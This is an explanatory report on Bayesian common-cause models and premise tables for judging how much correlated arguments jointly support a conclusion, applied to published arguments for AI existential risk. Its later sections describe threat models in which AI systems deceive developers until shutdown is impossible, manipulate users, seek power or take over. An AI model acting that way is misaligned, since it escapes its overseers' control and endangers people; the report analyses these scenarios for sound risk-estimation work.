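# Bayesian common-cause models of how much correlated arguments jointly support a conclusion

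## Arguments that depend on the same premise

Several arguments for one conclusion can depend on the same premise, often an unstated one. Such arguments tend to succeed or fail together, so they support the conclusion less than the same number of independent arguments would. Suppose that five engineers each send a town council a report that a footbridge is unsafe. One writes about metal fatigue, another about wind, a third about festival crowds. All five took their strain figures from the only gauge on the bridge, which is faulty and shows a dangerous strain whatever the load. The reports therefore give the council one reason to close the bridge rather than five, and that reason fails because the gauge would give the same readings if the bridge were safe.

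The council can find out that the five reports share a gauge, and it may have some idea how often gauges fail, even though it cannot see the fault itself. That is enough to start building a Bayesian common-cause model, which treats the shared premise ("the gauge works") as a variable with its own probability and makes the arguments depend on it. The joint support calculated from the model then includes the chance of a common failure.

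### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A person's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, so a councillor with a credence of 0.1 that a bridge is unsafe should have a credence of 0.9 that it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a bettor who breaks this rule, with credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She would accept a price of $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the claim is true.

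A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the credence in A on the assumption that B is true. The probability that two dice total twelve is 1/36, but it rises to 1/6 on the assumption that the first die shows a six. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, points out that people can often judge how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis when they would struggle to judge the hypothesis directly. In his example, someone at the next table in a casino calls out "twelve", and a listener wonders whether the caller is rolling two dice or spinning a roulette wheel. The dice give twelve with probability 1/36 and the wheel with probability 1/38.

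Dividing the first number by the second gives the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is about 1.06, so the call tells the listener next to nothing. (Pearl's name for it is the likelihood ratio. Some writers divide the other way round, among them Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Confirmation, Coherence and the Strength of Arguments*, so that for them a small number means strong evidence.)

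Bayes' rule says how far the evidence should move a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that a credence of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

In Pearl's burglar alarm example, an attempted burglary sets off the alarm 95% of the time, and something else sets it off on 1% of nights without a burglary, so the Bayes factor is 95. The prior probability of a burglary, before the alarm is heard, is 1 in 10,000 on a given night. Because this prior is so low, a householder who wakes to the alarm should have a posterior credence, after hearing it, of just under 1% that there is a burglar.

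In the bridge example, suppose this kind of gauge shows a dangerous strain on 90% of unsafe bridges and 10% of safe ones. A dangerous reading then has a Bayes factor of 9, so a councillor who starts at odds of 1 to 9 ends at even odds, a credence of 50%. If she applies the factor once for each of the five reports, she ends at odds of 6,561 to 1, a credence above 99.98%. But if the engineers only passed on the gauge's reading, her credence should be 50%. Bayes factors can be multiplied this way only under a condition that the reports do not meet.

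### Conditional independence and the common cause

The councillor can multiply the factors only if the reports are conditionally independent. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Here the reports must be independent given that the bridge is unsafe, and also given that it is safe.

Things that vary together can still be conditionally independent, usually because they share a common cause, a variable that influences them all. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in a 1956 book that when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for his example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the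 same restaurants. The food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, which makes 0.17 overall. Both actors are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were independent.

Suppose the manager learns that the food was tainted. Each actor is then ill with probability 0.8, and both are ill with probability 0.64. Learning that the leading man is ill no longer changes the probability that the leading lady is ill. The same is true if the manager learns that the food was fine, though the probabilities of illness are lower. In Reichenbach's phrase, the common cause screens off its effects from each other.

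Screening off can fail, most simply because there is a second common cause. If the two actors also share a freezing dressing room, their illnesses will still be correlated after the manager learns about the food, unless he also knows about the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stranger case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which a factory's process makes a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Given that the process is running, both appear with probability 0.8, where independence would require 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists, which is fair if the common cause principle is an empirical generalisation about the actual world. For model-building, the lesson is only that, as the encyclopedia's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns, not every common cause screens off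 its effects, so a modeller who assumes this independence has to defend it.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such assumptions. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it began. The nodes that point at a variable are its parents. The defining rule is that once a variable's parents are known, it is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. In the troupe's network, an arrow runs from the food to each actor, and the lack of an arrow between the actors represents the assumption that neither directly influences the other.

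The rule also greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. As Pearl notes, a full table of probabilities for n yes-or-no variables has 2 to the power n entries. A table for the bridge, the gauge reading and five reports would therefore have 128. If the reports depend only on the reading, and the reading only on the bridge, thirteen numbers are enough: one for the bridge, two for the reading and two for each report.

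### Two networks for the same five reports

The simplest network has an arrow from the bridge's true condition directly to each of the five reports. This would be right if each engineer had attached a separate gauge to the bridge. The reports would still be correlated, since an unsafe bridge makes all of them more likely, but they would be independent given the bridge's condition, so the councillor could multiply their likelihood ratios.

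The other network has an extra node, the gauge reading, between the bridge's condition and the five reports. One arrow runs from the condition to the reading, and five run from the reading to the reports. In this network, the reading screens the reports off from one another, but the bridge's condition does not.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, drew the same pair of diagrams for juries. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is right more often than not, and the votes are independent given the truth, then the majority vote of a large enough jury is almost certain to be correct. The theorem requires the first diagram. Dietrich and List argue for the second, because jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted "not guilty".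 The observer should now think the eleventh juror more likely to vote "not guilty", because the evidence must be misleading and the eleventh juror has seen it too. Under the first diagram, the ten votes would make no difference to that expectation. The same test can be applied to the bridge by supposing that it is in fact sound and asking whether five mistaken reports would make a sixth more likely. If so, the reports have something in common besides the truth.

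How much the choice of diagram matters depends on the probabilities involved. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give the example of two friends who both say there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the listener starts with a credence of 50%. The first friend's report raises it to 68%. The second friend's report raises it to 82% if the two heard different forecasts, and to 76% if they heard the same one. The second report still adds something in the shared case because friends sometimes garble a forecast, and their agreement makes garbling less likely. The published figures follow if each friend relays the forecast correctly 80% of the time. The five engineers are the extreme case, in which nobody garbles anything and reports two to five add nothing.

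The premise "the gauge works" enters the diagram as a second parent of the reading, because it is not an effect of the bridge's condition. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, set up a model of this kind. Their instrument either reports the truth about a test consequence of a hypothesis or produces positive and negative reports at random. They illustrate it with even chances that the hypothesis is true, that the instrument is reliable, and that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report. The test consequence holds with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is not. One positive report then raises the credence in the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%.

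With the same numbers, a second positive report brings the probability of the hypothesis to about 67% if it comes from the same instrument and to 70% if it comes from a new one. Repeating a reading on the same instrument helps because a random device would give a different result half the time and a reliable one never would, so agreement is some evidence that the instrument is reliable. With other numbers, as Pilditch and colleagues note in discussing this line of work, a second reading from the old instrument can support the hypothesis more than a reading from a new one. The town's gauge is different because a gauge stuck at "danger" would also give the same reading every time, so further readings from it are no evidence that it works.

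The same treatment covers engineers' reports, which are testimony, and arguments, which are sets of premises. In the Bayesian account that Hartmann and Trpin describe, a speaker gets a listener to raise her credence in the premises, and the listener then revises her other credences to fit, including her credence in the conclusion. They reject the change in the conclusion's credence as a measure of how good an argument is, partly because an argument can add information without changing that credence. For example, falling air pressure leads to rising air and cloud, which leads to rain. If someone already knows about the rising air and cloud, telling her about the pressure doesn't change her credence in rain. That may well be a defect in a theory of good argument, but it is the right result when the question is how much to believe the conclusion.

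### Routes and evidence

When a list of items all point to one conclusion, the items may be routes by which an event could happen or evidence for a claim, and people often confuse the two. For routes, the question is how probable it is that at least one succeeds, while for evidence it is how much belief in the claim should change.

The theatre troupe example shows both. The troupe needs an understudy if either lead falls ill, so each illness is a route to a changed cast. If the illnesses were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 31%. The shared food lowers it to about 27%, because it makes the actors more likely to be ill on the same night. If both actors are ill and the manager wants to know whether the restaurant is to blame, the same network applies, but the illnesses are now evidence about the food. His credence that it was tainted should rise from 10% to about 88%.

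To combine routes, one works out the chance that all of them fail in each state of the shared premise, then averages over those states. To combine evidence, one multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor of all the items taken together. Each answer has its own ceiling, which it approaches but cannot pass as more items that share the premise are added. If a footbridge could collapse in six ways and all of them require a flood, the chance of collapse cannot exceed the chance of a flood. In the thunderstorm case, the listener's credence cannot pass the 80% that the forecast alone would justify, however many friends relay it.

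Mixing up the tasks can lead someone to mistakenly count a sixth engineer's report as a sixth way for the bridge to fall down, or a newly imagined way for it to fall down as a sixth reading of the gauge. A new way for the bridge to fall down may raise the probability of collapse, but the increase should be calculated with the formula for routes, counting only cases that the other routes did not already cover.

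An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power caused by AI, might draw on a list of routes to it. These could include a system that seizes control of critical infrastructure, one that deceives its developers until they can no longer shut it down, and one that designs a pathogen in pursuit of some goal of its own. All three presuppose agency, which means that the system pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own actions to reach them, rather than only answering what people ask. Some versions also need fast capability gain, in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly, perhaps in months, that people have no time to notice a failure and correct it. Someone who comes to doubt one of these premises has to lower the probability of every route that needs it. This raises two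 separate questions: how high a probability of catastrophe the list still supports once the estimate allows for the shared premises, and how far several arguments that share them should move a person's belief. Because there are two common causes, settling the question of agency would still leave the routes that need fast capability gain correlated with each other.

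## Listing the arguments and finding the premises they share

The council in the bridge example can discover the shared gauge by asking the engineers where they got their figures. People who put forward an argument can't always answer the equivalent question, because the premise they share with others may be one that none of them wrote down. Finding it means taking the arguments apart:

1. Rewrite each argument as numbered premises and a conclusion.
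2. Add the premises that the argument needs but does not state.
3. Draw up a table with a row for each argument and a column for each premise, and mark which arguments need which premises.
4. Suppose that one of the premises is false and record which arguments still give a reason for the conclusion. Do the same for every other premise.
5. Merge arguments that differ only in wording.

Supposing a premise false is a way to check the marks in the table, because an argument can emphasize a premise and be just as strong without it. Merging arguments comes last because those worded differently often look distinct until their premises are listed side by side.

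### Supplying the missing premises

Some authors number their premises, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which has six. In most arguments, the premises take more work to identify. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith gives a case for concern whose only premise is that AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic".

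*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a fuller version of the argument. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities. If another species surpassed humans in these abilities, it would dominate humans in the same way. AI will essentially be such a species, so it will dominate humans.

The conclusion now follows, but the word "essentially" hides two premises. We can find them by imagining cases in which AI systems have the superior abilities and people stay in charge anyway. The systems might only answer questions and never act on their own, or they might act on the goals people meant to give them, which include leaving people in charge. The first case shows that the argument assumes AI systems will have agency, and the second shows that it assumes people will fail to give them the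 intended goals. Supporters of the argument tend to take agency for granted. For example, *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by Grace, Young and Hart (2024), who compiled the AI Impacts list, quotes a speaker who expects conflict because two species may both want something that only one can have.

It is best to add the weakest premise that closes the gap. "AI systems will pursue a single goal at any cost" would also explain why superior ability leads to domination, but the argument doesn't need a premise that strong, and adding it would make the argument look easier to refute than it is.

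### Linked and convergent premises

A mark in the table means that the argument fails without that premise. Whether it fails depends on how the argument's premises fit together. Informal logicians, who study arguments in everyday language, distinguish linked premises, which support the conclusion only in combination, from convergent premises, which each give a separate reason for it. Conway's *On the Distinction between Convergent and Linked Arguments* (1991) gives an example of each. The fact that smoking marijuana is illegal is a reason not to smoke it only if one should obey the law, so those two premises are linked. Someone who has promised to go into partnership with Harry, and would also make a lot of money by doing so, has two convergent reasons to join him, because either would be a reason without the other.

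Convergent reasons should have separate rows in the table. Otherwise, someone who learns that there was never a promise might also strike out the separate reason about the money.

Logicians disagree about how to distinguish linked premises from convergent ones. One proposal, which Conway finds in Trudy Govier's textbook among others, is that premises are linked if none is relevant without the rest. But suppose Nadine lays eggs and suckles her young. Each fact alone slightly raises the probability that she is a platypus, so under this proposal the two are convergent. Yet together they leave only the platypus and the spiny anteater, which nobody could work out by weighing each fact separately.

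Robert Yanal proposed an arithmetical test instead. If one premise alone gives the conclusion a probability p, and another alone gives it q, then convergent premises should together give it

p + q − pq

while linked premises should give it more. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.58. Conway tries it on two sharpshooters who each fire once at a man called Herman. One hits her target 80% of the time and the other 90%, so the formula makes it 98% likely that Herman is shot. This is correct if the sharpshooters miss independently. If the weaker one misses every target that the better one misses, the chance is only 90%. To use the test, then, one must already know how the lines of support depend on each other, which is what the test was supposed to reveal. Conway concludes that logic can do without the distinction.

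Goddu (2003), in *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*, argues that Yanal's test misclassifies even the textbook examples that motivate the distinction. The test can also fail when an argument has three premises. If one premise guarantees the conclusion, the formula gives 1 however the other two are related, so we cannot tell from the result whether those two are linked.

Part of the problem is that Yanal's formula applies to independent ways of producing an outcome, such as two bullets fired at the same target, whereas premises are often evidence. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, and it stays at 20% given either that today is Tuesday or that the neighbour's car is blue. The formula would combine the two 20% figures into a 36% chance of rain, although both facts are irrelevant.

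For the table, we can ask just whether the argument would still give a reason to believe the conclusion if the premise were false, without a general definition. Conway accepts that this question makes sense, and his examples show that the answer can be "yes, but a weaker one". When one of three witnesses who placed a suspect at the scene admits to having got the day wrong, the case against her is weaker but does not collapse. A yes or no is also crude for a premise such as agency, which a system can satisfy to different degrees.

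Supposing a premise false is different from having no evidence for it. If Nadine does not lay eggs, she can't be a platypus, but she might still be one if we just have no evidence that she lays eggs.

### The ten arguments in a table

The "second species" argument is one of ten on AI Impacts' list. In a footnote, the compilers warn that the arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe. They also invited readers to vote on how compelling each argument was. When a reader of a forum copy of the list asked for something more quantitative, the poll's organiser replied that asking for a likelihood ratio for each argument wouldn't work well because the ratios are not conditionally independent.

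The descriptions below condense AI Impacts' wording, but the marks are this report's interpretation. "Intended goals" stands for the premise that people will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend.

| Argument | In brief | Agency | Fast capability gain | Intended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare and are competent enough to achieve them | Needed | No | Needed |
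| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Needed, unstated | No | Needed, unstated |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People leave most decisions to more competent AI systems and lose control of the future | In one version | No | In one version |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | No | Needed | No |
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | No | No | No; stronger if false |
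| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | No | No | No |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do catastrophic harm that nobody wanted | No | No | No |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can leave everyone worse off | No | No | No |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects generally bring a higher chance of large risks | No | No | No |
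| Expert opinion | The median member of relevant expert groups often gives extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, such as 0.4% to 5% | No | No | No |

Fast capability gain has only one mark. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), which gives the longer version of that argument, describes two ways AI systems could take control. They could destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps after a burst of self-improvement, or gradually accumulate power and resources. Denying fast capability gain rules out only the rapid route.

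The argument from speed depends on fast change, but its stated premise covers changes in society and other technologies as well as in AI. The mark is based on a passage by Carlsmith that Grace, Young and Hart quote in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). He worries that highly capable AI agents might arrive so soon after the first serious warning signs that researchers and decision-makers have little time to respond. But people could also lose control through speed without any fast gain in AI capability, if ordinary AI systems sped up the economy just by being widespread.

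Whether the argument from inferiority needs agency depends on how AI systems come to make the decisions. People could lose control to systems without agency by following the recommendations of systems that only answer questions. But *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes a passage in which AI assistants manipulate their users and take on more and more decisions until they effectively control large corporations. This version requires the assistants to have agency and goals that nobody meant to give them.

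The human non-alignment argument is stronger if it is easy to give AI the intended goals, because a small group can then use AI systems to impose its own goals on everyone else. A model in which removing the difficulty makes every route to catastrophe less likely would be wrong about this one. The argument also fits the definition of AI catastrophe awkwardly, because the people who chose such a future would keep their power even though most of humanity lost it.

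An argument whose row has no marks may still depend on the others. None of the premises of the argument from expert opinion mentions agency, but many of the experts may have formed their opinions by thinking about the other nine arguments. If so, someone who comes to doubt agency should also give the experts' opinions less weight. The argument from powerful black boxes partly supports a premise of the argument from competent non-aligned agents, because developers who don't understand how their systems work will probably find it harder to give them the intended goals. The row for powerful black boxes has no mark because a powerful system that nobody understands could also cause a disaster by malfunctioning, without pursuing any goal.

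Denying agency removes the arguments from competent non-aligned agents and second species, along with the version of inferiority in which an assistant manipulates people. Denying that it is difficult to give AI the intended goals removes the same three, and denying fast capability gain removes only the argument from speed. The other six arguments survive every denial, as does the version of inferiority in which people just follow advice. The list therefore depends less on agency and fast capability gain than the opening example suggests, since all three routes there needed agency. But the number of surviving arguments is a poor guide to how much of the estimated risk remains. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from competent non-aligned agents would have to give up nearly all of her estimate if she denied agency.

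### Merging arguments

Rows with the same marks are candidates for merging. To decide whether to merge two arguments, the analyst can try to describe a catastrophe that fits one but not the other. This is hard for the competent non-aligned agents and second species arguments, because in both, AI systems with superior abilities and unwanted goals end up in control, so they count as a single route. The comparison with other animals is still some evidence that superior ability leads to control, but that is a premise of the merged argument. The manipulative assistants argument belongs to the same route because it describes a case of gradual takeover.

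The arguments from catastrophic tools and multi-agent dynamics also have identical rows, but only because neither needs any of the three premises. They should stay separate, because a terrorist with an engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe without the intense competition that the multi-agent argument depends on.

Large impacts and expert opinion are reasons to expect that some route exists, so they belong with the evidence rather than the routes. On this reading, the ten arguments reduce to seven routes and two pieces of evidence. Other readers may well get a different number, particularly if they treat black boxes as part of the merged route.

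### DeepMind's review of threat models

In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) looked for common elements in published threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. They sorted the models by the technical cause of misalignment and by the path from there to catastrophe.

They used two technical causes and two paths. The first cause is specification gaming, in which the feedback developers give during training rewards the wrong behaviour. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system meets situations unlike those in its training and competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The first path is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with the wrong goal gathers power because power helps it achieve that goal. The second is a harmful interaction among many systems that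 people rely on heavily and can't easily stop.

The accompanying *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) covers ten models, and eight of them involve misaligned power-seeking. One exception is Andrew Critch's story about automated companies that compete to maximise production until they use up resources that humans need to survive. In the other, by Paul Christiano, AI systems pursue easily measured goals so effectively that human values gradually stop shaping the course of society. Christiano's later comments suggested that he had power-seeking in mind too, but the reviewers analysed the story without it, partly because that version differed most from the other models.

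Eight out of ten is a much larger share than the two or three of AI Impacts' arguments that need agency. The DeepMind team considered only popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, so it left out cases where people use AI badly, which are close to what AI Impacts calls human non-alignment and catastrophic tools. How many arguments on a list share a premise therefore depends partly on how someone chose them. Only a minority of the arguments on each list involve fast capability gain. It matters most in Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", where a system's abilities suddenly outrun every technique for controlling its goals, while in Christiano's story, development is continuous.

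The review also shows that denying premises one at a time isn't always enough. Five of the models involve both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and the DeepMind team noted that these models would still hold if either one were absent. Someone who denied only one cause would find that all five still held, and might conclude that they did not depend on the technical causes. Denying both causes removes these five as well as the other five, each of which relies on one of the two. All ten share the premise that at least one of these failures will happen, which is roughly the premise that people will fail to give AI the intended goals. When an argument needs only one of two premises, the two should share a column headed "one or the other".

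*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023) called the classification inadequate because some of the technical causes needed finer distinctions. The DeepMind team also agreed on which threat model was most likely, assuming that misaligned AI had caused a catastrophe. The team pointed out that this is a separate question from how probable such a catastrophe is.

### Premises that are too broad

All of the AI Impacts arguments seem to share the premise that AI will be powerful, so it would have a mark in every row of a table of arguments and premises. But the premise could mean either that AI will have large effects on the world or, more strongly, that AI systems will be at least as capable as any human at nearly everything and much better at some things.

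On the weak reading, every argument depends on the premise, but few people would deny it. A premise that is almost certainly true is unlikely to make the arguments fail together. The strong reading is easier to doubt, but some of the arguments don't depend on it. The catastrophic tools argument, for example, requires only AI that can speed up dangerous research.

The model goes wrong when someone uses the weak reading of a premise to fill in the table and the strong reading to choose its probability. Suppose she has a credence of 0.99 in the weak premise and 0.6 in the strong one. If she marks every argument as needing "powerful AI" and then gives powerful AI a probability of 0.6, her model cannot give a catastrophe a probability above 0.6. It leaves out the risk in the other 40% of cases, where AI could be far from superhuman but still help someone design a catastrophic weapon.

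A column marked in every row may be a sign of this mistake, though sometimes all the arguments do share a premise, as the five engineers' reports did. A better test is to describe what the world would be like if the premise were false. If nobody can do this in any detail, or two people give very different descriptions, the premise needs narrowing before anyone assigns it a probability.

### One word for several claims

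The agents in "multi-agent dynamics" are any parties that compete, including companies and countries. The argument would work even if their AI systems only answered questions, so it doesn't require those systems to have agency, despite its name.

A shift in meaning is harder to notice within a single argument. Grace (2022) finds one in the term "goal-directed" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. One reason to expect goal-directed AI systems is that they would be useful, because a person could give the system an objective and leave it to work out what to do. But the usual reason to think such systems would be dangerous assumes something closer to utility maximisation, which means always choosing whatever best satisfies a fixed set of preferences. A utility maximiser has a reason to control any resource that could help it, so it comes into conflict with everyone else who needs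 resources.

Grace points out that many systems could fall between a thermostat and a utility maximiser. She imagines one built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, which reliably tidies a house but never looks for new ways to keep it tidy. People might pay well for this system, and it would have no tendency to take over the world. Commercial demand is therefore good evidence for a weak kind of goal-directedness, but the conclusion may require a much stronger kind. She thinks other arguments, such as those about systems becoming more coherent over time, may support the stronger kind better than commercial demand does.

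The same shift can distort the premise table. Agency in the weak sense already exists. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) mentions the competent agents in computer games, whose goals are opposed to the player's. Someone with these in mind will give agency a credence near 1, while someone thinking of utility maximisers may give it much less. If a person's credence in "agency" changes depending on which argument she has just read, she is probably using the word for more than one claim.

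The remedy is to replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs. If a premise then looks false, or the conclusion stops following, the analyst should split the column in two. For agency, one column could hold the premise that some AI systems will pursue goals over many steps, and the other the premise that some will seek power whenever it would help them. These premises are not independent, because a system that seeks power in this way must also pursue goals over many steps. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore count the same doubt twice.

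Existing comparisons of arguments can help fill in the columns, but their matches need the same check. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches claims from fourteen sources, with a warning that the matched entries are closely related concepts rather than identical terms. One of two closely related claims can be true while the other is false, and two arguments share a premise only if a single discovery would show that both had relied on something false.

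## Calculating the probability of an event that several routes could cause

A premise table shows which routes fail together. To calculate the probability of the event, an analyst also needs the probability of the shared premise and, for each route, the probability that it would cause the event if the premise were true.

Suppose an engineer lists five ways in which a serious flood could destroy a footbridge in the next thirty years. The water could scour the riverbed from under the piers, lift the deck off its supports, wash away the bank at one end, carry a fallen tree into the bridge, or carry a loose boat into it. All five need a flood, so the flood is the shared premise, S, and the engineer gives it a probability of 0.4. She thinks each route would destroy the bridge with probability 0.75 if a flood came, so each has a marginal probability of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Suppose for now that nothing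 else could destroy the bridge.

### The route formula

The easiest way to find the chance that at least one route succeeds is to start with the chance that they all fail. Without a flood, all five are certain to fail. With a flood, each fails with probability 1 − p, where p is its probability of success given S. If the routes are independent given S, the engineer can multiply these chances of failure:

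P(all routes fail) = [1 − P(S)] + P(S) × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the route formula:

P(at least one route succeeds) = P(S) × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

The probability that none of the five routes destroys the footbridge is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25⁵, or 0.6004, so the probability that it is destroyed is 0.3996. The table compares the formula's results with those the engineer would get by treating the routes as independent, each with probability 0.30.

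| Number of routes | With the shared premise | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.394 | 0.657 |
| 5 | 0.3996 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.4000 | 0.972 |

Routes beyond the third add almost nothing to the probability that the bridge is destroyed. With three routes, a flood would very probably destroy it already, and no route can destroy it without a flood. The expression in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the total can't exceed P(S). The independent calculation is wrong because it counts five separate chances of a flood, when all five routes depend on the same one.

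### When the correction is small

The two methods nearly agree if each route is unlikely even when S is true. Suppose each of the five routes would destroy the bridge in a flood with probability 0.05 instead of 0.75, which gives each a marginal probability of 0.02. The probability that at least one of them destroys the bridge is then 0.090 by the route formula and 0.096 by the independent calculation.

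The two totals are close because the shared premise affects only how often routes succeed together, which is rare either way. The five marginal probabilities add up to 0.10, which is slightly too high because it counts a case twice if two routes succeed in it. Five routes make ten pairs. With the shared premise, both routes in a pair succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.05², or 0.001, so subtracting the overlaps for all ten pairs lowers the total by about 0.010. With independent routes, that probability is 0.02², or 0.0004, so the total falls by 0.004.

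The correction can be large even when the marginal probabilities are low. A marginal probability of 0.02 could also come from a very rare flood, with a probability of 0.025, in which each route would succeed with probability 0.8. The probability that at least one of five such routes succeeds is then just under 0.025, about a quarter of what the independent calculation gives. The analyst therefore has to ask how probable each route would be if S were true.

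The answer also shows which estimates deserve the most care. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes a network of about 30 variables that he built from a plant pathologist's judgements about root disorders in apple trees. He shows that an error in the probability of a cause changes the probability of its effect by the size of the error multiplied by

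P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

This difference is never more than 1, so an error in the probability of the cause never produces a larger error in the probability of the effect. For the footbridge, the difference is 0.999 when each route has a probability of 0.75 given a flood. An error of 0.1 in the probability of a flood then changes the answer by almost 0.1, while raising one route from 0.75 to 0.85 adds less than 0.0002. When each route has a probability of 0.05, the difference is 0.226, so the same error in the probability of a flood changes the answer by about 0.023, while raising one route from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 0.033. The engineer should therefore study the river in the first case and spend more of her time on the bridge in the second.

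### Necessary premises and sufficient arguments

P(S) is a ceiling on the event's probability only if S is necessary for the event itself, not just for every route on the list. A bridge can also burn down, so if the engineer left fire off her list, 0.4 is a ceiling on the probability that a flood destroys the bridge, but the total probability that the bridge is destroyed could be higher. Similarly, a premise marked in every row of a premise table may still be unnecessary for the conclusion, because the table covers only the arguments someone thought of.

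The same distinction matters when the items on the list are arguments for a claim, such as the claim that the footbridge will be out of use at some point in the next thirty years. Each of the five routes supplies a sufficient argument for this claim. One argument is that there will be a flood, the flood will wash away the bank, and so the bridge will be out of use. The route formula gives a probability of 0.3996 that at least one of the five arguments has true premises. The claim is true whenever one does, but it can also be true when none does, for example if the council closes the bridge to repaint it. So 0.3996 is a lower bound on the claim's probability.

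Someone who becomes certain there will be no flood must give up all five arguments, and her lower bound falls to zero. But if she was sure all along that the bridge would need repainting, her credence in the claim should hardly change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a corresponding result for single arguments, which Patrick Suppes proved in 1966. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion, defined as 1 minus its probability, cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If an argument has three premises, each with an uncertainty of 1/11, its conclusion has a probability of at least 8/11. If it needs a fourth premise that is just as uncertain, this minimum drops to 7/11. In both cases the true probability could be higher, because the conclusion may have other support.

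The theorem gives a needlessly weak guarantee when the argument doesn't need all its premises. In the encyclopedia's example, the conclusion is "p, and either q or r", and the premises are p, q, r and an irrelevant claim s. Their uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11. A refinement by the logician Ernest Adams gives s no weight, because the conclusion follows without it. It gives q and r half weight each, because the argument needs only one of them. The conclusion's maximum uncertainty then falls to 3/11. This worst case occurs when q and r are always true or false together, so that having both is no better than having one. If q and r were independent, the uncertainty would be only about 0.12.

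A takeover by competent non-aligned agents can't be more probable than agency, but an AI catastrophe can be, because most of AI Impacts' ten arguments don't depend on agency.

### Leaks

A premise is often nearly necessary. A boat can break loose on a calm day, and a bank can slip after ordinary rain. Suppose that each of the engineer's five routes also has a 0.05 chance of destroying the bridge if there is no flood. If q stands for a route's probability of success without S, the formula gains a second term:

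P(at least one route succeeds) = P(S) × [1 − (1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ)] + [1 − P(S)] × [1 − (1 − q₁)…(1 − qₙ)]

The first term is still 0.3996. The leak, which is the probability that the bridge is destroyed if there is no flood, is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 0.226. The second term is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 0.95⁵), or 0.136, and the total is 0.535.

The total no longer has a ceiling below 1, because each new route adds to the leak as well as to the first term. It reaches 0.64 with ten routes and approaches 1 as more are added. It rises much more slowly than in the independent calculation, which gives 0.86 for only five routes that each have a marginal probability of 0.33.

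But a leak removes the ceiling only if new routes keep adding to the leak. If the five routes can't succeed without a flood, but a fire has a 0.05 chance of destroying the bridge in thirty years without a flood, the leak stays at 0.05 however many flood routes the engineer lists. The total then can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43.

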